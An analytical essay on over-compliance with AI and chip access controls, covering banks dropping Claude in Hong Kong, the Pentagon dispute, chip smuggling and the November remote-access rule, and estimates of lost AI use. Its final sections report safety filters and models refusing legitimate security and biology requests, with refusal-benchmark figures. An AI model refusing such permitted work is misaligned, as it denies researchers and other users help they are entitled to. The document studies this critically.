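Ownership is harder to judge when it has several layers. Suppose a Chinese group owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 percent of a Malaysian software firm. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese group 36 percent of the software firm, which is less than half. But the group controls the holding company, and the holding company controls the software firm, so the firm fails a test based on control. A reseller that looked only at the 36 percent would give the firm access.

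Anthropic may not always apply its own rules exactly. In October 2026, Meduza reported that users said they had lost their accounts after identity checks showed they had Russian passports. Some of them may have been in Russia or working for a Russian company, but a passport doesn't show where its holder lives or works. Closing accounts because of a passport alone would wrongly exclude Russians who had emigrated.

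Customers can also misunderstand the rules. On 11 November 2026, Russian media widely reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. They based this on Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which mostly clarified existing rules. Meduza compared the list of supported countries with the May version and found no changes. A company that first learned of the rule from these reports might have thought the rule was new and that it had complied until then.

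### Claude disappears from Hong Kong offices

In the spring of 2026, the American investment bank Goldman Sachs stopped offering Claude to its Hong Kong bankers, who had had access to it through an internal AI platform. According to a *Financial Times* account cited by Arámburo, Li and Roantree (Reuters, April 2026), Goldman had consulted Anthropic, taken a "strict interpretation" of their contract and concluded that its Hong Kong employees should not use any Anthropic product.

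JPMorgan Chase followed in June. *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bank removed Claude from its approved models in Hong Kong because of the wording of the licence. Staff elsewhere kept access. The US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, issued six days before the news, is a poor explanation for the decision because it covered two models and foreigners everywhere, while JPMorgan removed every Claude model in one city.

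The cryptocurrency exchange OKX restricted staff access to Claude only after its company account was suspended. In early August, it stopped giving Claude to staff based in Hong Kong or travelling through China, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 in *加密貨幣交易所OKX禁駐港員工使用Claude*. OKX said that some Hong Kong employees' access might not have fully complied with Anthropic's policy. It got its account back and said it would send those employees' requests to other suitable models.

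The phrase "strict interpretation" suggests that Goldman could have read its contract more generously. For example, it might have argued that its New York head office was the customer, and that a banker in Hong Kong was only seeing the output of an approved internal system. Anthropic's first public comment was also somewhat ambiguous. Its spokesperson said it had never officially "supported" Claude in Hong Kong, but companies often use that word about products that still work but that they no longer promise to fix.

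The 2024 cloud contract said that customers and their users "may only use" the service in supported countries, and the current standard terms also make this a condition of use. In August, Anthropic said that its policy does not allow people to use Claude in Hong Kong or mainland China. These limits apply to a banker using Claude from Hong Kong, wherever the bank's servers are.

Large banks often negotiate their own contracts, and neither bank has published its contract with Anthropic, so either contract might have allowed what the standard terms forbid. But both banks reportedly cited the contract as their reason, and Goldman had asked Anthropic first. Unless both had negotiated an exception and then ignored it, they were doing only what their contracts required.

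Goldman's treatment of other suppliers supports this reading. Its Hong Kong staff could still use Gemini and ChatGPT, and Arámburo and colleagues report that the decision did not extend to the bank's contract with OpenAI. Goldman removed only the model whose terms it had decided it was breaking. It would have had reason to remove every American model if it had mainly feared American policy towards China.

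Stanciuc suggests that two large banks reaching the same conclusion may be the start of an industry norm. Banks have followed each other out of risky countries before, partly because they feared being the last to leave. But JPMorgan's decision isn't much evidence of herding, because two banks with similar contracts would also reach the same conclusion independently.

If OKX over-complied, it was probably in particular cases such as travel. If an employee based in Hong Kong spent a week in Singapore and OKX kept Claude switched off during the trip, it might be refusing a permitted user. That depends on which OKX company employs the person, since a company registered in Hong Kong can't give its employees access to Claude in any country.

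Before 2026, Goldman, JPMorgan and OKX all gave Claude to people in a city that Anthropic didn't support. The two banks have large legal departments and long experience applying country-based rules, yet they stopped only after the limit had been in force for some time. These cases are better evidence that companies can overlook a provider's rule than that they apply it too broadly.

### What the banks had to fear

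Arámburo and colleagues note that mainland China's controls on American chatbots have mostly not applied in Hong Kong, where American companies set their own limits. The banks therefore faced a penalty from a supplier rather than from a government.

Under its standard terms, Anthropic can suspend all of a customer's access if a single user breaks the regional policy. Suppose a bank gives Claude to 40,000 employees, 1,000 of them in Hong Kong. The bank gets 52,000 employee-weeks of use a year from keeping Claude in Hong Kong, and would lose 40,000 if all its access were suspended for one week. If every week of use is worth the same, the bank should keep Claude in Hong Kong unless it expects more than 1.3 such suspensions a year. If a suspension would last ten weeks, the bank should withdraw Claude from Hong Kong if the chance of one in a year is more than 13 percent.

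A long suspension seems unlikely, because the customer can usually fix the problem by cutting off the users who caused it. OKX did roughly that and got its account back. The other penalties are also limited. The standard terms generally cap damages at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also require customers to cover certain third-party claims against Anthropic, but a breach of the regional policy alone doesn't trigger that requirement.

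Reluctance to break a contract knowingly is a simpler explanation for the banks' decisions than fear of a penalty, which doesn't explain them very well. Once Goldman had consulted Anthropic, it could no longer say that it had misunderstood the policy.

Customers also have little reason to risk a generous reading of Anthropic's terms. American courts sometimes interpret an unclear contract against the company that wrote it, but under these terms neither side counts as the author. Most disputes go to private arbitration, so a customer that won would probably not create a public precedent that others could rely on.

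This could change as more companies have to enforce the same rules. According to EconoTimes, from 20 November 2026, services that connect users directly to OpenAI's models need OpenAI's approval and must investigate suspected violations. A small service that depends on OpenAI for most of its business has far more to lose from a suspension than Goldman does from losing Claude, so it may consider it safer to turn away a questionable customer than to investigate one.

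### A supplier the Pentagon rejected

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk limits which suppliers a company may use, wherever its staff are. A judge has blocked the Defense Secretary's broader order, so contractors have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work only.

A shipbuilder that uses Claude to design a warship has to stop, but it can keep using Claude for any ferries it builds. A supermarket chain with no Pentagon contracts doesn't have to do anything.

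The shipbuilder may still decide to drop Claude everywhere. Suppose it makes $50 million a year from Pentagon work, and using Claude instead of the next best model earns it another $500,000 a year on ferries. If it thinks keeping Claude raises its chance of losing the Pentagon work by more than 1 percentage point, it should drop Claude. The court's decision to block the wider order may not reassure the company much, because if it loses its next bid, it may never find out whether its use of Claude mattered.

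The supermarket has much less reason to leave, so its hesitation would need another explanation. It might expect the government to widen the ban, worry that a long legal fight will distract Anthropic, or see a chance to negotiate a discount. Only the first reason would have much to do with over-compliance, but all three would look the same to Anthropic, because the customer would stop responding in each case.

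This makes Anthropic's account of its losses hard to interpret. A company that asks an American court to suspend a government order before trial generally has to show that the order will cause harm that a later payment couldn't repair. Anthropic therefore had good reason to collect every example of a customer who left or wavered, and little reason to look for customers who hadn't noticed the dispute. Also, if a customer paused a deal in March and signed it in May, a court filing from April would record only the pause.

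Customers' later behaviour is more informative. Goldman and JPMorgan are useful examples because banks care a lot about their relations with the government, and most of their work has nothing to do with the Pentagon. Goldman removed Claude from Hong Kong the month after the designation, but not from the whole bank. JPMorgan's staff outside Hong Kong still had it in June. Goldman's engineers were still using Claude Code in the autumn, after the government had won its appeal.

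These examples make it unlikely that large banks left Anthropic in large numbers. They don't rule out that defence contractors, who had more to lose, did so, or that companies still choosing a supplier avoided Anthropic. A company that signs with a competitor instead rarely makes the news. To measure over-compliance properly, researchers would need to compare contractors' purchases for commercial work with those of similar companies that have no Pentagon contracts, before and after March 2026.

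### Blocks on Chinese models

Companies also block suppliers without being told to, as Microsoft did with DeepSeek and Alibaba did with Claude Code. Both sell competing products, so security may not have been their only reason.

Governments in several countries have also tried to restrict DeepSeek, but a restriction on officials' devices doesn't bind private companies. A company that copies the restriction isn't necessarily over-complying, because it may share the government's worry about security. In that case, it would keep its own ban even if the government dropped the official one. It would be over-complying if it thought the model was safe but banned it because its lawyers had misread the restriction as covering everyone.

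The products a company bans can help show its reasons for banning them. DeepSeek's own chatbot sends users' questions to DeepSeek, but a company can download the open-weight model and run it on its own computers without sending DeepSeek anything. A company worried only about its data can therefore ban the chatbot and allow the downloaded model. Banning both makes sense if the company also fears hidden flaws in the model or wants to be able to tell a government customer that it uses no Chinese AI.

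That last reason is close to de-risking, because the company refuses a whole class of suppliers to avoid an argument about one of them. But refusing them may also be good business. If a customer will pay more for a product with no Chinese components, a company that avoids those components is meeting demand, not over-complying.

### Goldman's limits on coding tools

In October 2026, Goldman took AI coding tools away from many of its traders and bankers, this time for reasons unrelated to any access control. Cornelißen reports in *Goldman Sachs* (2026) that the bank had let these employees use Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools for months. An updated internal policy then reserved the tools for engineers and "strats", the quantitative specialists who work between trading and technology.

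Traders had used the tools to monitor clients' trading and produce texts and charts, and some had built models of their positions. The affected teams had no internal replacement in early November, and some staff were angry. As recently as July, Goldman's technology chief, Marco Argenti, had praised employees outside his department for building software with AI and passing it on to the bank's developers.

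PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) gives Goldman's reasons as productivity and risk management. A trader can now produce a working program in an afternoon, but somebody has to check it, maintain it and find the cause when it gives wrong prices. Cornelißen finds the bank's explanation thin and thinks the underlying problem has more to do with rules and training.

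A country or ownership rule could not explain who lost access at Goldman, because engineers kept the same product from the same supplier and the limits also covered GitHub's tools, which come from Microsoft. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is an equally poor explanation, since Goldman would have been very unlikely to respond to it by limiting Claude Code to the people who use it most.

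A count of Goldman employees who lost Claude in 2026 would include both the Hong Kong bankers and the traders. It would exaggerate the effect of access controls, perhaps by a lot, because the October policy wasn't confined to one city. The same problem arises at JPMorgan. A month after the news about Hong Kong, the bank said on an earnings call that it was advising its workers to think twice about their AI use, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026). A fall in Claude use at the bank that summer could have come from either decision.

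### Are regulated companies more cautious?

Four heavily regulated banks have made quite different choices about AI coding tools. Goldman limited them to specialists, while BNY, another American bank, runs more than 400 AI-enabled solutions on an internal platform with its own controls. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they submit. MUFG, a Japanese bank, built its own alternative to Claude Code. Regulation alone can't explain these differences, which suggests that fear of regulators isn't the main influence on how companies use AI.

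The Hong Kong cases fit a little better with the idea that the companies with the most compliance experience are the most careful. Goldman and JPMorgan reportedly acted after reading their contracts, while OKX acted after a suspension. ByteDance was even less careful, paying for engineers' personal subscriptions although Anthropic's rules excluded the whole company.

But these companies also differ in how much obeying required them to give up. Goldman and JPMorgan could obey by giving up Claude in a single city, where Goldman's staff, at least, still had other leading American models. ByteDance would have had to give it up everywhere. Obeying was therefore much easier for the banks, and even a company with no fear of regulators might have done the same in their place. A fairer comparison would be between a bank and a less regulated company, such as an advertising agency, with similar Hong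 Kong offices and the same contract with Anthropic. Such an agency could easily have made the same decision without any newspaper reporting it.

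## When do companies evade AI controls instead of over-applying them?

The trade in AI chips is the best evidence against the idea that companies refuse more customers than they have to. US prosecutors have charged 17 people over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Data centres in South-East Asia built part of their business renting chips to Chinese companies that couldn't import them. A company that compares profit with expected penalties will refuse a small, doubtful customer but may keep a forbidden one worth billions.

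### Smuggled chips and rented chips

The US has barred Chinese companies from importing advanced American chips directly since 2022. The ban loosened a little in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain sales to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

Companies get around the ban in two main ways. Some smuggle chips by buying them through a company in another country and shipping them to China, which is illegal. Others rent chips that stay in a country such as Malaysia and use them over the internet, which was mostly legal until November 2026. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's old advisory opinions put cloud computing outside the export controls.

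The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and the chip designer Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba. Running the chips in Malaysia for Alibaba may have been legal at the time, but shipping them to China without a licence would not have been. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) says no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November.

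According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. Nvidia may have learned something new from the request, or it may have stopped only because investigators were getting close. Either way, it wasn't refusing Megaspeed out of general caution about customers with possible links to China.

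The size of the deals helps explain why companies evade controls in some cases and over-apply them in others. Suppose a chip seller earns a 10 percent profit on $12 billion of sales, or $1.2 billion. A penalty as large as HSBC's $1.9 billion would deter it only if it thought the chance of having to pay was more than 63 percent. If a client is worth $20,000 and the penalty is $50 million, a chance above 0.04 percent is enough to deter a company from serving that client.

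That comparison is a little unfair because penalties can grow with the sale. US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of an illegal export, which here would be $24 billion. A seller that expected the maximum would refuse the sale if the chance were above 5 percent. A large seller's caution therefore depends a lot on whether it expects the maximum or something closer to what other companies have paid.

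The departments' statement gives only totals for other cases. They said prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". Even $2 billion would average more than $100 million per defendant. They also said monetary penalties in export cases of all kinds were eighteen times higher than under the Biden administration, but gave no amounts. The departments were answering public criticism of the Megaspeed investigation that week, so they had reason to choose flattering figures. The charges also don't measure the smuggling that investigators missed.

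Fines deter small resellers even less, because the owners may be able to close the business and reopen under another name. Criminal charges against the owners are a much stronger deterrent, but only if investigators can find and arrest them.

The rented chips are in some ways better evidence against the thesis than the smuggled ones. Some criminals will break any ban if doing so is profitable. But data centres that rented chips to Chinese companies were mostly serving lawful customers whom the US government plainly didn't want to have those chips. A nervous bank would probably have turned such customers away. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), an anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data centre project says that operators may have signed up for large amounts of electricity and reserved half of it for Chinese clients, because the profit could outweigh what they would owe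 for electricity they never used. He is only one source, but he describes companies taking a large financial risk to serve the kind of customer that an over-complying company avoids.

### What the November rule requires

The new rule is meant to stop this renting. Unusually, the Treasury, which also enforces sanctions against banks, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to BIS.

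The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets two licence requirements, one of which applies worldwide and depends on the data centre's customers. Under this requirement, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (which for export controls includes Hong Kong). US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking who the customers are.

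If a data centre starts providing that much computing power to such companies after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had nothing to do with the original export. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The department will judge each application individually.

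The other requirement is that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the department considers unusually risky for diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can therefore get new chips without a licence, but a Malaysian-owned one can't, even if all its customers are Malaysian.

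Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the number of bits it handles in each operation. An Nvidia H100, announced in 2022, scores about 16,000, so it takes about 750 of them to reach the threshold, and fewer of Nvidia's newer chips.

The number is exact, but an operator may struggle to decide which chips to count. The operator has to combine the chips in "linked data centres", meaning sites connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator has 500 H100s in Johor and 400 in Bangkok, all serving Chinese companies. If the sites are linked, the operator is above the threshold even though neither site is above it alone. Many cloud companies connect their sites to some degree so that one can take over when another fails, and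 it may not be obvious when connected sites count as linked. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese companies separate from the rest.

There is also an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see on shopping sites and social media. An operator may struggle to tell whether a customer is staying within the exception, because the same chips could recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night.

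Like Anthropic's ownership rule, the November rule covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, but not a Singapore company with no parent and a 10 percent shareholder in Shanghai. The November rule also requires exporters and data centres to look for *any* direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries. They therefore have to investigate the Shanghai shareholder, even though the shareholding alone doesn't bar the customer.

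### Who might refuse too much, and who might ignore the rule

The rule is only weeks old, so nobody can yet measure its effect on customers. The theory does suggest which ones to watch.

Small Chinese customers are the most likely to suffer from over-compliance. A start-up in Shenzhen that rents ten H100s uses just over 1 percent of the threshold, and an operator with no other Chinese customers could serve it without a licence. But checking the start-up costs money, and the operator has to track its total across Chinese customers. An operator that earns most of its money from American and local customers may decide it is simpler to have no Chinese customers.

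Operators may also worry about what they did before November. Morrison Foerster describes some of the department's claims about the legality of earlier data centre projects with Chinese users as "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the old guidance might drop its remaining Chinese customers to look more cooperative, although this wouldn't change what it had already done. It might also expect stricter rules. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that US lawmakers were trying to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill.

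The rule also puts pressure on governments. The department said it would consider import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. This in effect makes Malaysia responsible for preventing evasion, and it has a lot to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

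On 24 November, after the US added Megaspeed and six related companies to its trade blacklist, the Malaysian trade ministry said the country's investment authority would advise data centres not to host these companies, lease space to them or provide them with services. The listing bars the companies from buying advanced chips, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. The advice seems to go further than the listing, since leasing space isn't selling chips. It may still be sensible, because a company suspected of diverting chips could use the space to run some. If the advice does amount to over-compliance, the Malaysian government would be more responsible for it than the data centres that did as it asked.

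Some lenders pulled back even earlier. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reported on 13 November, three days before the rule became public, that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stopped, according to banking executives. Banks have an ordinary reason not to lend to a project that might lose its main customers. It would be de-risking if they were also refusing projects with no Chinese customers. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective, and that projects were likely to struggle for funding if they relied heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply. If he is right, investors are mostly judging projects individually.

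Companies are more likely to evade the controls when Chinese customers make up a large share of their business. An operator that has reserved half its capacity for Chinese clients would lose half its expected business by refusing them. It can apply for a licence, but it might also accept a doubtful claim that a customer only runs a recommender system, or rent to a Singapore middleman without asking who the final user is. The rule covers indirect access, so using a middleman wouldn't make the arrangement legal, but it would make it harder to detect. A Chinese company could also get 2,800 H100s by renting 700 from each of four unconnected operators. Each operator would be below the threshold and might not know about the others.

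The former data centre manager expects that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". Even if this forecast came true, it wouldn't show over-compliance, because much of that capacity might have served customers who now need a licence.

The February deadline should provide better evidence. If operators drop customers who rent ten chips but apply for licences, or find excuses, to keep those who rent thousands, they will be behaving as the comparison of profit and penalty predicts. If they keep their small Chinese customers, as the rule allows, worries about over-compliance will look exaggerated. If they drop large customers without applying for a licence, their fear of the US government must be stronger than the chip trade's history suggests.

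### A rule on subsidiaries that keeps being postponed

Another US rule could produce a similar test. A company on the Entity List, the department's trade blacklist, can sometimes get round it by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025, the department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. About six weeks later, in November, it suspended this affiliates rule for one year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then postponed the rule's return until 10 January 2027.

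During the suspension, a listed company's subsidiaries don't fall under the same restrictions unless the department names them individually, as it did with Speedmatrix. An exporter could take advantage of this by selling to subsidiaries that haven't been named, or it could be cautious and refuse to sell to any of them. Comparing exporters' sales to unnamed subsidiaries before, during and after the suspension would help show which response was more common. A fall in sales during the suspension would be especially strong evidence of caution, because the government had just made those sales easier.

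Even so, an exporter that refuses a sale may not have misjudged the current rule. The department filed the latest extension on 5 November, four days before the suspension was due to end, and extended the suspension by only two months. A company negotiating a six-month supply contract in December 2026 can't know whether the January deliveries will be legal. Refusing the contract may be reasonable, although the customer still loses a supplier over a restriction that isn't in force.

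### Which companies behave like banks?

The table compares the conditions under which banks became cautious with those facing AI developers, cloud companies that rent out chips, and chip resellers. The entries are rough judgements, and companies within each group vary a lot.

| | Banks | AI developers | Cloud companies | Chip resellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a licence | Complete | Usually low | High if they need new chips in the five countries | High for lawful sellers; smugglers don't apply |
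| Past penalties | Up to $8.9 billion | Anthropic lost two models for 18 days | Little for renting, which was mostly legal | Criminal charges against individuals |
| Profit from one risky customer | Often less than the cost of checks | Small for most accounts | Large for big tenants | Can be enormous |
| Ability to identify users | Good for direct customers, poor for other banks' customers | Poor without identity checks | Good for big tenants, poor for those they rent to | Know the buyer, may not know where chips end up |
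| How easily a refused customer finds another supplier | Hard if several banks leave | Easy for most tasks | Harder since November | Easier for those who pay more |

The banking comparison fits large cloud companies best, provided that Chinese customers are a small part of their business. Such a company needs a steady supply of American chips, just as an international bank needs access to dollars, and a small customer isn't worth risking that supply. It can also identify its larger customers fairly well. When exporters apply to sell certain advanced chips to China, the conditions in the Federal Register (2026) already require a list of remote users with an ultimate parent in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A cloud company that refuses every Chinese customer would therefore struggle to argue that it couldn't sort them.

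A data centre built mainly for Chinese clients may own the same chips and face the same rule, but it would lose much more by refusing those clients. It has good reason to apply for a licence and, if it doesn't get one, to look for a way round the rule.

The comparison works for AI developers' small accounts, which bring in little money and are hard to check, but less well for their large customers. Anthropic gave up some large customers when it introduced its ownership rule, but a developer with less money, or less interest in keeping the technology from Beijing, might have kept them.

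The comparison with correspondent banking is weakest for small chip resellers. One illegal sale may earn more than the whole business is worth, and a reseller that plans to break the law won't have applied for a licence, so the risk of losing one won't deter it. Large chip companies have a lot to lose, but their biggest customers are also worth far more to them than a typical foreign bank was to its correspondent.

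Banks weren't always cautious either, and in 2005 some were evading controls for profit. BNP Paribas and HSBC both broke the rules before their large penalties, and German banks' foreign affiliates often lent more to sanctioned countries while their head offices lent less. Banks may now be more cautious than chip companies partly because they have already faced large penalties. If the US government imposes a penalty of several billion dollars on a large chip company, the others may start refusing customers, as banks did after 2012.

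## How much beneficial use of AI is lost?

Most people who lose access to one AI model can use another that is nearly as good, so their loss is small. The loss is much larger for people without a good substitute, such as biologists whose everyday questions set off safety filters and firms that no leading developer will serve. Nobody can calculate the total loss, because nobody knows how many lawful users companies turn away.

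### How to calculate a loss

Losing a model costs a user whatever that model adds to the best one left, plus the trouble of changing:

*loss = (value of the refused tool − value of the best tool left) × amount of work affected + cost of switching*

Suppose an accounting office has 20 employees, and its favourite model saves each of them three hours a week. The office loses that model but can still use two rivals, the better of which saves 2.7 hours. If an hour is worth $50, each employee loses $15 a week. Over a 46-week working year, the office loses $13,800. Each employee also spends 15 hours moving files and learning the new tool, which costs the office another $15,000. The total is $28,800 in the first year and $13,800 in each later year.

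If the office could use no AI, each employee would lose $150 a week, and the office would lose $138,000 a year. Having two rivals therefore prevents about four-fifths of the loss in the first year and nine-tenths afterwards.

A short interruption costs much less. The office would lose less than $800 if its model were unavailable for 18 days, as Fable 5 was for Anthropic's customers in June 2026, and it already had another model that saved 2.7 hours a week.

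All these figures are assumptions. For real users, some parts of the formula are much better known than others:

| Part of the formula | What anyone knows about it |
|---|---|
| How much better one model is than another | Measured, but on test tasks |
| How much time AI saves at work | Workers' own estimates, mostly with older models |
| How many people companies wrongly refuse | Unknown |
| What switching costs | Mostly guesses |

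The gap between models depends a lot on the work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives these scores for leading models in November 2026:

| Type of work | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierCode 2.0) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| Business workflows | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Scientific research | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
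| Paid freelance projects | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% | Not given |

A firm that automates business workflows might lose nothing by moving from Fable to Google's Gemini, but one that gives AI whole freelance projects would get about half as many acceptable results from GPT-6 Astra as from Fable. The loss also depends on why the firm can't use Fable. If a filter blocks its request, it can still use Anthropic's Opus, but if Anthropic's ownership rule excludes it, it loses Opus too and can only replace Fable with another company's model.

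Anthropic chose these tests and sells the model that scores highest on most of them. The scores also don't measure how much money someone would lose by using a less accurate model. An accountant who checks every figure anyway may hardly notice a slight drop in accuracy, but one who relies on the answers could lose a client over one mistake.

### How much employers influence use

The amount of work affected depends on how many people would have used the tool. Employers seem to influence that number strongly, even when they don't forbid anything.

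Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They compared workers who had the same occupation and were similar in age, gender and experience, but whose employers took different approaches to chatbots:

| Employer's approach | Have used a chatbot at work | Use one daily |
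|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% | 7% |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% |
| Encouragement, company chatbot and training | 93% | 28% |

In a company of 1,000 such workers, that is the difference between 70 and 280 daily users. Some of the difference probably comes from the workers, since keen users may persuade their employer to buy a chatbot or may choose an employer that has one. But firms' age, size and other recorded characteristics explained very little about which employers encouraged chatbots, and many similar firms had made different choices.

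About 43 percent of employers encouraged chatbot use, another 21 percent allowed it, and about 6 percent prohibited it. Bans had been more common in the first year after ChatGPT's release. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that many non-users in the earlier Danish survey mentioned employer restrictions as a barrier. Employers imposed those restrictions mostly because they worried about confidential data and wrong answers, not because of a government's or developer's access controls.

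By late 2024, more use was probably being lost at employers that did nothing than at employers that banned chatbots. A nervous employer can reduce a model's use without blocking it, by leaving it available and never mentioning it. Nobody would count that as a refusal, so a measure of access controls based on refusals would leave out this lost use.

The lost use had little visible effect on pay. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey to official records and found that chatbots had no effect on average earnings or hours, ruling out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch. This was true even for daily users and for workers whose employers encouraged chatbots. Yet 19 percent of workers whose employers offered all three kinds of support said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users who saved time spent it on other work tasks, so the benefit may have been better work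 or higher profits for their employers, neither of which the study measured. Some workers may also have overestimated the time they saved.

The 2024 survey probably understates what a firm would lose now, because the models of 2026 are far more capable. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of companies that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, up to March 2026. It found that use grew rapidly, both because more companies joined and because existing customers used it more. Among American public companies, the customers were mostly larger, more valuable and more research-intensive than the rest. A restriction that reaches those companies will affect a lot of work, but they can also afford lawyers and a second supplier.

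Switching also becomes harder once a company has built a model into its own systems. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a Chinese medical-device company with about 9,000 workers that built its staff assistant on DeepSeek's models and trained it further on its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. Replacing DeepSeek would mean repeating much of that work, which would take far more than the 15 hours per person in the accounting example. But the company got a useful assistant without ChatGPT or Claude, neither of which it could lawfully buy from the developer. Its loss from the American restrictions was only the difference between that assistant and the one it might have built on an American model.

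### Harmless questions that filters block

Developers also use safety filters, smaller AI systems that check requests and block those that look dangerous. A filter usually can't tell whether a question about a virus comes from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack, so it may block both. This resembles forced over-inclusion, but it applies to questions rather than users.

AI models have refused legitimate requests from security workers for years. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of the requests, and 43.8 percent of those about making a system harder to attack. They refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6 percent of the others, perhaps because attackers often claim to be authorised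 too. The refusals include vague answers, so some of these students did get a little help.

Biologists get even more refusals on some newer models. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 61 legitimate tasks based on published research and 46 dangerous tasks that hide the danger in an attached file. One legitimate task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, a step towards an antivenom, while a dangerous one was to produce a protein that turned out on inspection to be a toxin. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software running it, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent for the legitimate tasks and from 1 to 62 percent for the dangerous ones.

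Nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often than the dangerous ones. Most refusals came from the developer's filter, before the model had processed the task. The filters seem to have reacted to words such as "toxin" and "pathogen", which were deliberately kept out of the dangerous tasks. The legitimate tasks were full of such words, so the 74 percent refusal rate is much higher than an average biologist would see. Wintermute and colleagues also point out that the legitimate tasks weren't perfectly safe, and that a developer could reasonably refuse some of them.

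Models wrongly refuse low-risk questions less often. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on 144 biology questions that they thought every model should answer. Most models answered more than 98 percent of them. The strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrongly refused about 24 percent, mainly those close to a dangerous topic.

### Fable's wide safety margin

Anthropic chose to block many harmless requests when it released Fable 5. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it wanted to release the model quickly and safely "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". When a filter blocked a request, Opus 4.8 normally answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

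The filters affected some people much more than others, which that average doesn't show. Someone planning a holiday would almost never notice them, while a biologist might rarely get an answer from Fable. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested the model on 120 exam questions. The filter blocked all 15 from high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but none of the 45 about mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The test was small and its author is unknown, but the result fits Anthropic's later admission that the filters blocked almost all biology questions when Fable launched.

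The stricter filter that came with Fable's return on 1 July blocked more harmless requests from programmers, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past a filter still doesn't reach anything dangerous. It made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

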